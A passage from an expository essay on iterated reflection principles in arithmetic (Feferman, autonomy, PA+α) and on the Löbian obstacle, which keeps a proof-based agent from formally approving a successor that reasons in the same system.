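A simplified version for Goldbach's conjecture shows how. Suppose a program lists axioms while searching for a counterexample to the conjecture, and let W be the system with those axioms. As long as the program finds none, it lists the axioms of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on. If it ever finds one, it lists the soundness schema for W itself. If the conjecture is true, W has exactly the axioms of PA+ω, though it is defined in an unusual way.

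Let W+1 be W plus the uniform soundness schema for W. W+1 proves Goldbach's conjecture because a counterexample would make W contain its own soundness schema and so be inconsistent, which the soundness schema for W rules out. But W+1 would prove the conjecture even if it were false, because W and W+1 would then both be inconsistent. The proof therefore gives us no reason to believe the conjecture unless we already know that W is just PA+ω, which we can't know without knowing that the conjecture is true.

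For sentences with more quantifiers, Feferman used the rule mentioned earlier that derives ∀x φ(x) from all its instances. Joseph Shoenfield had shown that the rule still proves every true sentence of arithmetic even when a program has to generate the proofs of the premises. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes how Feferman simulated the rule by repeating the uniform schema along a carefully selected code for an ordinal. Someone has to select this code, as with W.

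We could instead try to follow one long path of codes that eventually proves every arithmetical truth. Feferman showed that such paths exist, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* reports that identifying one is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves. Feferman emphasised that the results therefore have limited significance for what we can know. *Feferman's completeness theorem* also treats the bound on α as a negative result. For every arithmetical truth, some code for a fairly small ordinal proves it, so we can't use the smallest such ordinal to measure how hard a truth is to prove.

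The usual precaution, called autonomy, allows a reasoner to move on to stage α only after proving, at an earlier stage, that the code for α describes an ordinal. This rules out tricks like W, because the proof would require the conjecture. Halbach notes that a reasoner starting from PA can still go through at least every stage below ε₀. But autonomy would not have prevented the contradiction in R(ω+1), since ω+1 is certainly an ordinal, so a reasoner needs a suitable starting point as well as a suitable path.

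### What an agent believes outside its logic

The implicit commitment thesis suggests a simple answer to the Löbian obstacle. An agent that acts on proofs in T already treats T's theorems as true of its surroundings, just as a chess program chooses moves as if it had the right rules. On this view, the agent's belief that T is sound is about how T relates to the world and lies outside T. Löb's theorem limits what T proves, so it does not rule out this belief. The agent can then trust a proof in T whoever found it, and rely on a successor that acts on such proofs.

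The answer is right that Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent from being built to rely on T, but relying on T is different from being able to conclude that whatever T proves is true. The chess program, for example, follows its rules without representing whether other programs that follow them will play legal moves. The answer is attractive because people do trust their own reasoning without proving it sound, and it would be odd to define trust so that no reasoner could trust itself.

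If the belief has no effect on the agent's decisions, the parent still can't prove that building the successor is safe, so it refuses, as before.

Suppose instead that the parent may use the belief to infer that the successor's act is safe. The parent then decides what to do by reasoning in T+1, even if its designers store the extra principle in a separate part of the program. It can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in T. But this successor lacks the belief, so it can't approve a copy of itself. If we give the successor the same belief, it also reasons in T+1, and the parent needs T+2 to approve it.

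If the belief covers every decision that depends on it, and the agent can use it in proofs like any other axiom, then the system with that axiom added proves its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, that system is inconsistent.

A weaker version of the proposal works if T is sound. It lets the agent do whatever φ permits once it learns from any source that T proves φ, which is the same as the relaxed rule described earlier. Under this rule, the agent can rely on an assistant's proofs, but it still can't hand over control to a successor whose actions it can't foresee.

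Repeating the commitment doesn't remove the difference between parent and successor either. Designers could let an agent use every T+α for which it has proved, at an earlier stage, that α is an ordinal. If T is PA, all the resulting theorems are true, and the agent can prove much more than PA can. But a computer can list the theorems that this procedure produces, so they belong to a single formal system, and that system does not prove its own soundness schema. The designers may see that the whole procedure is sound, but the agent can't prove it, so it still can't use this argument to approve a successor that follows the same procedure.
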